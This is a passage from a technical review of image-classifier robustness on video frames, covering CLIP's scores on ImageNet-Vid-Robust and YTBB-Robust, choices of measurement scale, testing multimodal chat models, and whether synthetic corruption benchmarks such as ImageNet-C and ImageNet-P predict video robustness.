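CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained to match 400 million web images with their accompanying text. To use it as a classifier, a tester supplies a list of class names, usually in phrases such as "a photo of a squirrel", and CLIP returns the name that best fits the image. This use is called zero-shot because CLIP was not trained on labelled examples from the test's classes. The largest version scored 95.3% on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors and 89.2% on pm-10. On YTBB-Robust it scored 95.2% and 88.5%. Shankar and colleagues call it significantly more robust and more accurate than anything else they tested.

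CLIP's accuracy on these frames is far above that of the ImageNet networks, but part of the difference arises because ImageNet's labels must be translated into the video dataset's. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, gives the YouTube class "person" as an example. ImageNet has no such class, so an ImageNet classifier's prediction for a person counts as correct only if it is "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP could use the word "person" itself.

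Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP with a fixed final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, so it had the same restriction as the other networks.

| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, video's own class names | 95.3% → 89.2% (6.1) | 95.2% → 88.5% (6.7) |
| CLIP, ImageNet labels | 89.1% → 77.2% (11.9) | 68.7% → 63.1% (5.6) |
| NoisyStudent | 88.0% → 82.1% (5.9) | 67.7% → 63.5% (4.2) |
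| ResNeXt-101, Instagram images | 85.8% → 72.2% (13.6) | 68.9% → 57.7% (11.2) |

On the YTBB-Robust anchors, all three models restricted to ImageNet's labels score between 67% and 69%, which suggests that the labels limit accuracy. The extra training on ImageNet doesn't seem to explain CLIP's lower score. Radford and colleagues found that this training made no significant difference to CLIP's accuracy on either video collection, evidently compared with a zero-shot version that also used ImageNet's class names. Nearly all of the 26-point gap on the YTBB-Robust anchors therefore comes from the class names.

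The ceiling also affects the drops in accuracy. If the label list contains no suitable answer for an object, a model fails on the anchor frame and on every neighbouring frame, so that object adds nothing to the drop. Models restricted to ImageNet's labels may therefore look steadier on YTBB-Robust than they would with a suitable list.

Smaller versions of CLIP can be compared with standard networks of the same design. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, averaged anchor and pm-10 accuracy into one score. The two transformers in the table, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, are a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

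| Design | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: standard, CLIP | YTBB-Robust: standard, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.1, 64.9 | 50.1, 56.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.8, 71.3 | 53.1, 61.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 77.7, 74.0 | 63.6, 61.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.8, 80.3 | 64.8, 64.1 |

CLIP is ahead for both ResNets and slightly behind for both transformers. Its low scores on YTBB-Robust suggest that this test also used ImageNet's labels. When restricted to those labels, CLIP has no consistent advantage on video frames.

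CLIP's reputation for robustness comes mainly from comparisons that start from ImageNet accuracy. The CLIP version of ViT-B/16 scored 66.9% on ImageNet, against 84.2% for the standard version, yet the two were almost equally accurate on video frames, so CLIP has a high ρ in the comparison between photographs and frames. Radford and colleagues' headline result, that CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts, is also this kind of comparison, so it doesn't show that CLIP's answers are steadier from one frame to the next.

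Web-trained models may also have seen some of the test images. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training images for copies from 35 test collections and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. They acknowledge they could not check how many copies their software missed among 400 million images. Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap may explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. Because the measured overlap was low, copies probably don't explain most of CLIP's advantage, but the question remains open for the video frames.

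### The verdict depends on the scale

With the same scores, CLIP can rank as one of the most robust models or as the least robust, depending on how the tester measures the loss of accuracy. The table uses the ImageNet-Vid-Robust scores given above.

| | Drop in points | Share of anchor accuracy kept | Error rate multiplied by | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.0 | 78% | 1.5 | 0.63 |
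| ResNeXt-101, Instagram images | 13.6 | 84% | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| NoisyStudent | 5.9 | 93% | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| CLIP, ImageNet labels | 11.9 | 87% | 2.1 | 0.88 |
| CLIP, video's own class names | 6.1 | 94% | 2.3 | 0.90 |

With the video's class names, CLIP loses 6.1 points of accuracy and ResNet-50 loses 15.0. But CLIP's error rate more than doubles, from 4.7% to 10.8%, while ResNet-50's rises by about half, from 32.5% to 47.5%. CLIP's log-odds also fall further. All three comparisons are correct. They differ because a six-point loss is small relative to 95% accuracy but large relative to a 5% error rate.

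Effective robustness has the same problem, because the tester has to choose a scale for β. As the previous section showed, a straight line in ordinary percentages also fits the ImageNet networks well. Extended to CLIP's anchor accuracy of 95.3%, that line predicts a pm-10 accuracy of about 80%, which would give CLIP a ρ of about +9 points. The rough log-odds line predicts 91%, which gives a ρ of −1.5 points. None of the seven networks used for the log-odds line exceeds 78% on the anchors, so the data can't show which line is right at 95%.

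The two versions of CLIP give some reason to prefer log-odds here. They share the same encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and differ only in how they turn those numbers into a label. Their log-odds fall by almost the same amount (0.88 and 0.90), although one loses twice as many percentage points of accuracy as the other. If log-odds are the right scale, the better class names made CLIP more accurate but no steadier. On YTBB-Robust, however, the falls differ widely (0.25 and 0.95), probably because the ImageNet labels cause so many constant failures there.

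CLIP's log-odds fall by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.74 for the seven ImageNet networks. But CLIP gets so few anchors wrong that its figure has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, assuming that a set passes only if its anchor does. CLIP's larger fall could therefore be due to chance and doesn't establish that it is less steady than an ordinary ImageNet network, though nothing in the log-odds suggests that it is steadier.

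NoisyStudent has the smallest fall in log-odds and, by a narrow margin, the smallest drop in percentage points. It keeps a share of its anchor accuracy within a percentage point of CLIP's, and its error rate grows by about as much as ResNet-50's. The case that NoisyStudent is unusually steady for its accuracy is stronger than the same case for CLIP, because it depends less on the choice of scale.

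For someone choosing a model to use, the absolute failure rate usually matters more than these comparisons. CLIP with suitable class names fails in 10.8% of frame sets and ResNet-50 in 47.5%, so CLIP is the better choice. The comparisons are more useful for deciding what to improve next. CLIP mislabels far fewer anchors and is unsteady in far fewer sets, but unsteadiness accounts for a larger share of its failures. In 56% of the sets where CLIP fails (6.1 / 10.8), it labels the anchor correctly but a neighbour incorrectly, compared with 32% for ResNet-50 (15.0 / 47.5).

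### Fine-tuned CLIP and later models

Developers often fine-tune CLIP for a particular task, which can make it worse on other kinds of image. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT. It averages the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, from before and after fine-tuning:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

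Averaging the weights with α = 0 gives the original CLIP, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. For the video frames, they fine-tuned only a final layer on ImageNet. With a single layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. They tested only the anchor frames.

| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors | YTBB-Robust anchors |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 95.9% | 95.8% |
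| After fine-tuning | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| Averaged, best α | 96.5% | 96.0% |

With α = 0.5, the averaged model recovers nearly all the lost accuracy on one collection and most of it on the other. On ImageNet, it scores 83.7%, compared with 85.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 76.6% before. But the fine-tuned scores are close to those Radford and colleagues obtained with ImageNet's labels, so much of the lost accuracy on YTBB-Robust probably reflects unsuitable class names. Wortsman and colleagues give no pm-10 scores, so we can't tell from their results whether averaging makes a model steadier.

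Later work on CLIP-type models has focused on other natural shifts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that models from *OpenCLIP*, an openly available family of CLIP-type models, lost some effective robustness when fine-tuned on ImageNet but kept a significant part of it. CLIP-type models trained on a captioned version of ImageNet had no effective robustness. Learning from captions is therefore not enough by itself, and the variety of the web images used for training probably matters more.

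A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no pm-10 scores on either frame set for newer CLIP-type models, for DINOv3 and similar encoders that learn from images without labels, or for multimodal chat models. CLIP's scores from 2021 are the highest found. They are weak evidence of what current models can do, because models have improved greatly since then and high accuracy on the anchors was already achievable.

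The closest recent work, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), tested CLIP and DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, on nine synthetic edits such as JPEG compression, brightness changes and blur. One of its measures is the cosine similarity between the encoder's output vectors for the original and edited images, which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A tester could calculate this for an anchor and its neighbour without labels. It would not replace pm-10 accuracy, because a tiny change in the encoder's output can change the predicted label when the decision is close, while a large change may leave the predicted label unchanged. To get a pm-10 score for a DINO-type encoder, the tester has to train a classifier on top of it, and the score will depend partly on that classifier's training images and labels.

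### Testing a chat model

A multimodal chat model takes an image and a written question and replies in text. If asked what a frame shows, it might reply "a small brown rodent on a branch" for one frame and "squirrel" for the next. The tester should list the test's class names and ask for exactly one of them, to avoid judging whether such replies agree.

With an open-weight model, the tester can enforce the list of permitted answers through constrained decoding. A chat model produces its reply piece by piece, and constrained decoding blocks any piece that can't lead to a permitted answer. In their test of swapped frames, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas used it to allow only "yes" or "no" in one task and only valid frame numbers in another. If a commercial service doesn't offer this option, the tester can number the classes, ask for a number, and count any other reply as an error. The report should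 state how many errors were of this kind.

The class names should stay in the same order for every frame in a set. When Hradil and Sánchez Villegas asked Qwen3-VL-8B where in a sequence two frames had been swapped, it strongly favoured position 2 regardless of the right answer. A chat model may also favour certain places in a list of classes, so changing the order between frames could alter its answers in a way that looks like flicker. Repeating the whole test with a second order would show how much the scores depend on the order. Each frame also needs a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them.

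Chat models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same frame. Testers can reduce this randomness, but small differences in the processors' arithmetic may still change a few answers, as happened in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*. Such changes especially affect pm-10 accuracy. As calculated earlier, a model with an independent 1% chance of error on every frame would classify every frame correctly in only 82% of sets with 20 neighbours. Its accuracy would drop by 17 points, about as much as a typical ImageNet network's, even though differences between frames had no effect.

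A simple control is to show the model the anchor again in place of each neighbour. If a set has 20 neighbours, the tester asks about the anchor 20 more times and counts the set as passed only if every answer is right. In the example, this repeated-anchor score would also be about 82%, so chance would explain the whole drop. If the repeated-anchor score were 95% and pm-10 accuracy 82%, the 13-point difference would be due to the frames. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 21,070 neighbours, so the control adds about 21,000 questions. Using a random sample of a few hundred frame sets would require fewer questions but give a wider margin of error.

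The same idea works for the answer-change rate, but the tester then needs at least two answers for every frame, including the neighbours:

frame effect = D(anchor, neighbour) − ½ × [D(anchor, anchor) + D(neighbour, neighbour)]

D is the chance that two separate answers, one for each frame in the brackets, differ. Suppose a model answers "squirrel" 90% of the time on the anchor and 60% of the time on the neighbour, and otherwise answers "rabbit". Two answers on the anchor differ 18% of the time, two on the neighbour differ 48% of the time, and one from each differ 42% of the time. The frame effect is 42 − ½ × (18 + 48) = 9 points. It would be zero if the model gave each answer at the same rate on both frames. Repeating only the anchor would be misleading because the result would depend on which frame was the anchor. Here it would be 42 − 18 = 24 points, but with the frames swapped it would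 be 42 − 48 = −6 points.

Calculating ρ for a chat model also requires a new β. The existing lines come from networks restricted to ImageNet's labels, so choosing from the video's own class names would give a chat model an advantage, as it did CLIP. CLIP models of several sizes, all given the same list of names as the chat model, could supply a fairer line. They would also reach higher anchor accuracies than the ImageNet networks, so the line would not have to extend as far beyond its data.

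## Whether synthetic corruption benchmarks can stand in for video

Testers who lack suitable footage often use altered photographs instead. A program can blur thousands of labelled photographs in minutes, the labels stay correct, and nobody has to review pairs of frames. Researchers disagree about whether the results predict robustness on video. Gu and colleagues found that robustness to small shifts and colour changes predicted video robustness almost perfectly, while Taori and colleagues found only a weak relation for colour changes. Much of the disagreement comes from which networks each team compared and whether it controlled for their accuracy on ordinary images.

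### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by altering ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five strengths, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because testing a network on fog after training it on fog doesn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar conditions. They supply four other corruptions, including speckle noise and changes in colour saturation, for checking a model before the test.

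Some corruptions do more damage than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Here Eₛ is the share of images that the network gets wrong at strength s. The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. Relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on unaltered photographs from its Eₛ values, so it measures only the error that the corruption adds.

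A network can have a better corruption error than AlexNet but a worse relative corruption error. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's average error from 44% to 84%, and a newer network's from 24% to 66%. The newer network's corruption error is 66 / 84 = 79%, a clear improvement. Its relative corruption error is (66 − 24) / (84 − 44) = 105%, because fog raises its error by 42 percentage points, compared with 40 for AlexNet. ResNet-50's actual averages are similar, at 76.7% and 105.0%. Similarly, on video frames, pm-10 accuracy rose from AlexNet to later networks, but the drop hardly shrank.

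The advantage of ImageNet-C is that the tester controls what changes in each image. If a network recognises a photograph but not its foggy copy, the fog caused the error, and the tester knows how strong the fog was. A video frame, by contrast, may differ from its anchor in pose, lighting and focus at once.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the corruptions and their weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Nobody knows those frequencies, so ImageNet-C weights its 15 corruptions equally, and seven of them are noise or blur. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations, which are among the most ordinary changes in video.

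The corruptions are also much stronger than the changes between neighbouring frames. In Taori and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on unaltered photographs and an average of 41.6% on corrupted ones, a loss of more than 34 points. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust it lost 15 points, even though pm-10 accuracy scores the model on its worst prediction among up to 20 neighbouring frames.

### ImageNet-P

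ImageNet-P, from the same paper, is closer to video. It turns each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly. In eight of the ten types of sequence, each frame is made by altering the previous one, for example by shifting the image sideways one pixel, or by rotating, tilting, enlarging or brightening it. The other two types add new random noise to the original photograph for each frame.

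The score is the answer-change rate described earlier, divided by AlexNet's rate and averaged over the ten kinds of perturbation. ResNet-50 scored 58.0%, so its answers changed a little over half as often as AlexNet's, and the larger ResNeXt-101 scored 43.2%. Because these scores are relative to AlexNet's, they can obscure frequent changes. When the photograph gradually changed size, ResNet-18's answer changed between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time.

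A classifier that scores well on ImageNet-C may not score well on ImageNet-P. VGG networks were less robust to corruptions than ResNets, but some gave predictions that were at least as steady on ImageNet-P's sequences. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network, made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions but made its predictions less steady. A tester who wants a substitute for video therefore has more reason to start with ImageNet-P than with ImageNet-C, but neither Gu and colleagues nor Taori and colleagues included ImageNet-P in their comparisons with video.

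ImageNet-P still treats the scene as a flat picture. When the photograph slides sideways, the squirrel and the distant trees move by the same amount. If a real camera moved sideways, the squirrel would move further across the image than the trees, revealing some of the background behind it.

### Corruptions that follow the geometry of the scene

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, address this weakness with 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each part of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical formula:

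foggy colour = t × clear colour + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−βd)

The distance to the object is d, β sets the thickness of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. If β is 0.05 per metre, the camera receives 78% of the light from a squirrel 5 metres away and 5% of the light from a tree 60 metres away.

Kar and colleagues imitate a moving camera by turning a photograph into a cloud of points in space, moving a virtual camera along a path, and combining the views into one blurred image. Nearby objects blur more than distant ones. Some of the views include areas that were hidden behind objects in the photograph, so a separate program generates the missing pixels.

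For fog, focus and motion blur, the method needs only a depth estimate, which software can make from an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Other corruptions require a full 3D model of the scene. One of these, view jitter, is the closest in the collection to a set of video frames because it produces slightly different viewpoints to check for flicker. A tester can't simply apply it to ImageNet, because it needs the 3D model.

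Even with perfect geometry, the scene is static, so the camera can move around the squirrel but not show it turning its head. Kar and colleagues also mainly tested models that estimate depth and surface orientation, so their experiments provide little evidence about how well the corruptions predict a classifier's results on video.

### Two sets of correlations

Gu and colleagues applied ten distortions, each at five strengths, and calculated the conditional accuracy of each of their 24 networks on the distorted images. They then measured the correlation between these scores and the networks' conditional accuracy on neighbouring frames. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 that they lie on a falling straight line.

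Taori and colleagues instead correlated effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They left out the standard networks, which they had used to fit the prediction, and kept those with special training, modified designs or extra data. The table gives their results for the comparison of anchor-frame accuracy with pm-10 accuracy.

| Change to the image | Gu and colleagues | Taori and colleagues, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Taori and colleagues, YTBB-Robust |
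|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.97 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Hue | 0.95 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Shot noise | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

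(Taori and colleagues also tested versions saved as JPEG files. The table uses the versions without this extra compression.)

The order of the eight changes that both teams tested nearly reverses between the first column and the others. Saturation, brightness and contrast have the three highest correlations in the first column and the three lowest in each of the others, while JPEG compression goes from second-lowest to highest. Contrast becomes misleading, since networks that withstood contrast changes better than expected tended to do worse than expected on video.

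Taori and colleagues summarise their correlations for colour changes as 0.1 to 0.5. For brightness and saturation, their pm-10 figures range from 0.15 to 0.38, including the JPEG versions, and the higher values come from comparing photographs with anchor frames. Their reply to Gu and colleagues also mentions hue, but their list of tests includes neither hue nor translation, so two of Gu and colleagues' three best substitutes remain unchecked.

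### Why ordinary accuracy raises the correlation

Taori and colleagues mainly object that ordinary accuracy affects both scores. More accurate networks keep more of their correct answers both on neighbouring frames and when the saturation changes. The two scores will therefore rise together across a group of networks even if robustness to saturation changes is unrelated to robustness on video.

Four invented networks show how far this can go:

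| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Right after a saturation change | Right on a neighbouring frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 90% | 93% |
| B | 75% | 92% | 92% |
| C | 87% | 96% | 97% |
| D | 87% | 98% | 96% |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.84. But at each level of accuracy, the network that does better on the saturation test is less steady on video, so using that test to choose between A and B, or between C and D, would select the wrong network for video.

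Using conditional accuracy doesn't remove the problem, because it also tends to be higher for more accurate networks.

A standard formula estimates how much of a correlation would remain among networks of equal accuracy:

correlation at equal accuracy = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the original correlation, and a and b are the correlations of the two scores with ordinary accuracy. Gu and colleagues' correlation table doesn't include ordinary accuracy, so we have to assume values for a and b. For saturation, r is 0.96. If a and b were both 0.97, the remaining correlation would be 0.32, close to what Taori and colleagues found. If they were both 0.90, it would be 0.79, and saturation would still be a good substitute. The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on a and b.

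Given the uncorrected correlation, a saturation test could rank ordinary designs of very different accuracy fairly well. But ordinary accuracy, which the tester already has, would probably rank them about as well.

### Mixing two kinds of network

Gu and colleagues' 24 networks fall into two separate groups, the 12 trained from scratch and the more accurate 12 pretrained on ImageNet. If pretraining improves two scores at once, pooling the groups creates a correlation between them. Its size follows from a simple formula, provided that the groups are equally spread out and differ by the same distance on both scores:

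r = (w + g) / (1 + g), where g = q(1 − q)D²

Here w is the correlation within each group, q is the share of networks in one of the groups, and D is the distance between the group averages in within-group standard deviations. The groups' accuracy ranges given earlier suggest that D is roughly 5 for ordinary accuracy. If q were 0.5 and the groups were as far apart on both robustness scores as on accuracy, g would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 25 = 6.25. The pooled correlation would then be 6.25 / 7.25 = 0.86 even with no correlation within either group. A within-group correlation of only about 0.7 would raise it to 0.96.

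This estimate is rough, because the robustness scores may be less widely separated than the accuracies, but mixing the groups very probably inflated the highest correlations. It didn't inflate every correlation, since the one for pixelation was −0.10. Pretraining evidently did little to help networks withstand pixelation. Calculating each correlation separately within the two groups of 12 would show how much of it came from mixing the groups.

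The small number of networks also limits how precisely we can rank the distortions. If the 24 networks were independent, a correlation of 0.96 would have a 95% interval from about 0.91 to 0.98, which also includes the correlations for translation, hue and brightness. The interval for JPEG compression would run from about 0 to 0.69. The true uncertainty is greater, because each design appears twice and several designs are closely related.

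### Other differences between the studies

Taori and colleagues also blame the lack of human review in Gu and colleagues' data. That lack probably can't explain why the order reversed, since review changed the accuracy drop on Shankar and colleagues' collections by less than two points.

The choice of networks probably matters more. None of Gu and colleagues' networks had been trained on colour changes or noise, while Taori and colleagues' collection includes networks trained on contrast, fog, JPEG compression and several other corruptions from the test. A network trained on contrast will do far better than expected on that test without necessarily becoming steadier on video, which weakens the correlation.

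The scores differ as well. Gu and colleagues looked at the average neighbour, and Taori and colleagues at the worst one. Gu and colleagues also trained all their networks on YouTube frames, whereas Taori and colleagues mostly tested networks trained on ImageNet and applied the corruptions to ImageNet photographs. (In their reply, Taori and colleagues describe the earlier networks as ImageNet models, which overlooks this training.)

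Gu and colleagues asked which distortion best ranks ordinary networks of varying accuracy, while Taori and colleagues asked whether networks that are unusually robust to a corruption are also unusually steady on video. The second question is closer to what people usually want from a robustness benchmark.

### Are corruptions "largely uncorrelated" with video?

Taori and colleagues conclude that synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness weakly at best. In an appendix they describe synthetic measures and steadiness on video as "largely uncorrelated", apart from resistance to adversarial attacks, but this description does not match their table.

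| Natural test | Average over corruptions | Average over adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, a re-creation of ImageNet's test set | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet, objects at unusual angles and in varied settings | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, photographs to anchors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, photographs to anchors | 0.50 | 0.35 |
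| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchors to pm-10 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchors to pm-10 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.65 accounts for 42% of the variation in effective robustness, and one of 0.52 for 27%. This is too little for corruption benchmarks to replace a video test, though "largely uncorrelated" understates the relationship. Corruption robustness predicts effective robustness better on the video tests than on the other natural tests in the table. The evidence for the general claim that synthetic robustness doesn't carry over comes mainly from the still photographs.

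The best substitute also depends on what the tester wants to measure in video. Gaussian blur had the highest correlations (0.67 and 0.57) for the change from photographs to anchor frames, while resistance to adversarial attacks did best for steadiness between frames.

But adversarially trained networks may account for much of the relation with steadiness. These networks are steadier on video than their low accuracy predicts (see the previous section). They also withstand noise and JPEG compression well, but Taori and colleagues found that they do worse with contrast changes. A compact group of networks with these traits would produce the pattern in the table, with positive correlations for noise and JPEG compression and a negative one for contrast.

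Taori and colleagues' list contains 13 such networks among the 116 non-standard ones, not counting AdvProp networks, which use adversarial images but keep their ordinary accuracy. If the 13 lay four standard deviations from the rest in the same direction on both scores, and the scores were otherwise unrelated, g in the earlier formula would be 0.112 × 0.888 × 16 = 1.6 and the correlation would be 0.61. If they lay above the rest on one score and below them on the other, as they might for contrast, the correlation would be −0.61. The distance of four standard deviations is invented, but the calculation shows that 13 networks could produce correlations as large as the published ones.

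So Taori and colleagues' figures may have the same problem as Gu and colleagues', with adversarially trained networks in place of pretrained ones. Their results on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, show how much the grouping of networks can matter. Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.35 with effective robustness across all non-standard networks, but 0.76 among those with special training other than adversarial training. Taori and colleagues released their data, so somebody could repeat the video calculation without the adversarially trained networks.

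### Training on the corruption

Training a network to withstand a corruption can leave its drop in accuracy on video almost unchanged. Taori and colleagues tested a network trained on images with altered saturation. Changing the saturation lowered its accuracy by only one point, compared with 12 for a baseline without this training. On video, its accuracy fell by 18 points and the baseline's by 19.

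Even the one-point improvement may be due to chance. The baseline appears to be a ResNet-50, but Shankar and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 dropped by only 15.0 and 13.2 points on the two collections. Two ordinary ResNet-50s therefore seem to differ by more than the improvement from saturation training.

Shankar and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, Gaussian blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression, using one for each network. Here is the network they chose to represent this group:

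| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 67.5% → 52.5% (15.0) | 57.0% → 43.8% (13.2) |
| With noise or another corruption in training | 68.8% → 53.2% (15.6) | 62.3% → 45.7% (16.6) |

The training didn't shrink the drop on either collection. It did raise accuracy, especially on the YTBB-Robust anchors, where it added 5.3 points. But it added only 1.9 points to pm-10 accuracy there, so the drop grew. A developer who looked only at pm-10 accuracy might mistake the network's general improvement at recognising objects in video frames for greater steadiness.

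These experiments are strong evidence against saturation or noise training as a cure for flicker, but weaker evidence against using the corruptions as tests. A synthetic test can stop predicting performance on video once a network has trained on the distortion it uses, so a saturation test might still be informative for networks that never trained on saturation changes. Anyone using a synthetic test should at least find out which distortions each network was trained on.

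Adversarial attacks are the exception, because the correlation agrees with the results of adversarial training described in the previous section.

### How far apart are neighbouring frames?

Gu and colleagues argue that adversarial robustness doesn't directly measure robustness to natural changes, because neighbouring frames differ far more than an adversarial image differs from its original. They compared 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart and measured the largest change in any pixel's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255. This averaged 213 across the pairs, with a standard deviation of 49.1. Adversarial tests usually allow a change of at most 16, and only 1.6% of the pairs were within that limit. Among pairs where the network classified the anchor frame correctly and its neighbour incorrectly, fewer than 0.01% were within it.

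Neighbouring frames can look alike despite these large numbers, because the largest change in a single pixel is a poor measure of what a person sees. Suppose a white cat in front of a dark fence moves by the width of one pixel. Some pixels along the edge of the cat go from nearly white to nearly black, a change of more than 200, but the picture looks the same to a person.

An average over the whole image can give the opposite answer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. If one value changes by 213 and the rest stay the same, the average change is about 0.001. If every value changes by 8, the average change is thousands of times larger, although the largest change is far smaller. By Gu and colleagues' measure, only the second image lies within the adversarial limit.

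If the failing pairs came from the same 10,000, a loss of about 3% would mean roughly 300 of them, far too few to establish that the share within the limit is below 0.01%. The result would mean only that none of the 300 was within the limit, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 1%.

The measurement shows that a guarantee against changes of up to 16 doesn't cover neighbouring frames. Training against such changes could still be useful for video, and Taori and colleagues' results suggest that it has some effect. A better comparison would correct for movement before measuring the difference, so that moving a cat one pixel to the left wouldn't count as a change.

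Kar and colleagues made their corruptions as strong as those in ImageNet-C by matching them on SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of two images. A tester could try the same approach to create corruptions about as strong as the changes in a frame set, though SSIM is also sensitive to small shifts that people don't notice.

### The case for well-chosen corruptions

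The strongest support for synthetic tests comes from still photographs. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blur tracked performance on real blur. They also introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images. A ResNet-50 without special training misclassified 63.9% of them. After training on a combination of two kinds of heavily altered images, it misclassified 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes rose only from 7.9% to 8.0%.

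Hendrycks and colleagues call this clear evidence against the view that such training can't help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues later tested the same network and agreed that it was unusually robust on ImageNet-R. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that no method they tried on photographs of shopfronts helped much when the photographs came from France instead of North America. They conclude that some training methods help with changes of texture and fine detail but not with other changes, such as a change of country.

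The two sides disagree less about the facts than their abstracts suggest. The ImageNet-R results matter little for video, because a video doesn't switch from a real object to an embroidered version of it between frames. The blur result is more relevant because moving objects and cameras do cause blur, so a blur test may predict how well a classifier handles raw footage. The test is less likely to predict pm-10 accuracy on the reviewed collections, because annotators removed neighbouring frames whose blur had changed significantly.

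Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argue that the problem is the selection of corruptions. If a benchmark contains five similar kinds of noise, it measures nearly the same ability five times. To detect such duplication, they use a score from their companion paper, *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), which measures how much training on one corruption helps with another. Suppose training on noise gives a network 30% of the improvement on blur that training on blur would give, and training on blur gives 50% of the improvement on noise that training on noise would give. The overlap is the average of the two, 0.4.

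Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 corruptions into six categories according to their overlaps and drew benchmarks from them at random. Using 21 networks, they correlated the average drop in accuracy on each benchmark with the drop on five natural collections.

| Synthetic benchmark | Average correlation with natural drops |
|---|---|
| Six corruptions from two categories | 0.668 |
| Six corruptions from three categories | 0.694 |
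| Six corruptions from six categories | 0.716 |
| Eighteen corruptions from six categories | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.702 |
| ImageNet-P | 0.650 |

For the same number of corruptions, more varied sets did better. Six corruptions from six categories even did slightly better than ImageNet-C's 15. Balance between categories also helped, since replacing some corruptions so that a few categories dominated lowered the average correlation for sets of 12 from 0.740 to as little as 0.680.

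These correlations look much higher than Taori and colleagues', but they don't account for differences in ordinary accuracy. Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that comparing drops makes sense only for networks of similar accuracy, but write that all their experiments meet this condition. This is hard to accept because their networks include a ResNet-18, which scores about 70% on ImageNet in Taori and colleagues' tests, and a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images, which scores about 84%. The objection to Gu and colleagues' correlations therefore applies here too.

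The advantage over ImageNet-C is also small given that only 21 networks were compared, and it reverses on ImageNetV2, where ImageNet-C had a correlation of 0.857 and the balanced sets 0.785. The advice to cover many kinds of change evenly is sensible, but the study did not test whether it produces a better substitute for video, since none of the five natural collections contains video frames.

### Synthetic changes applied to video

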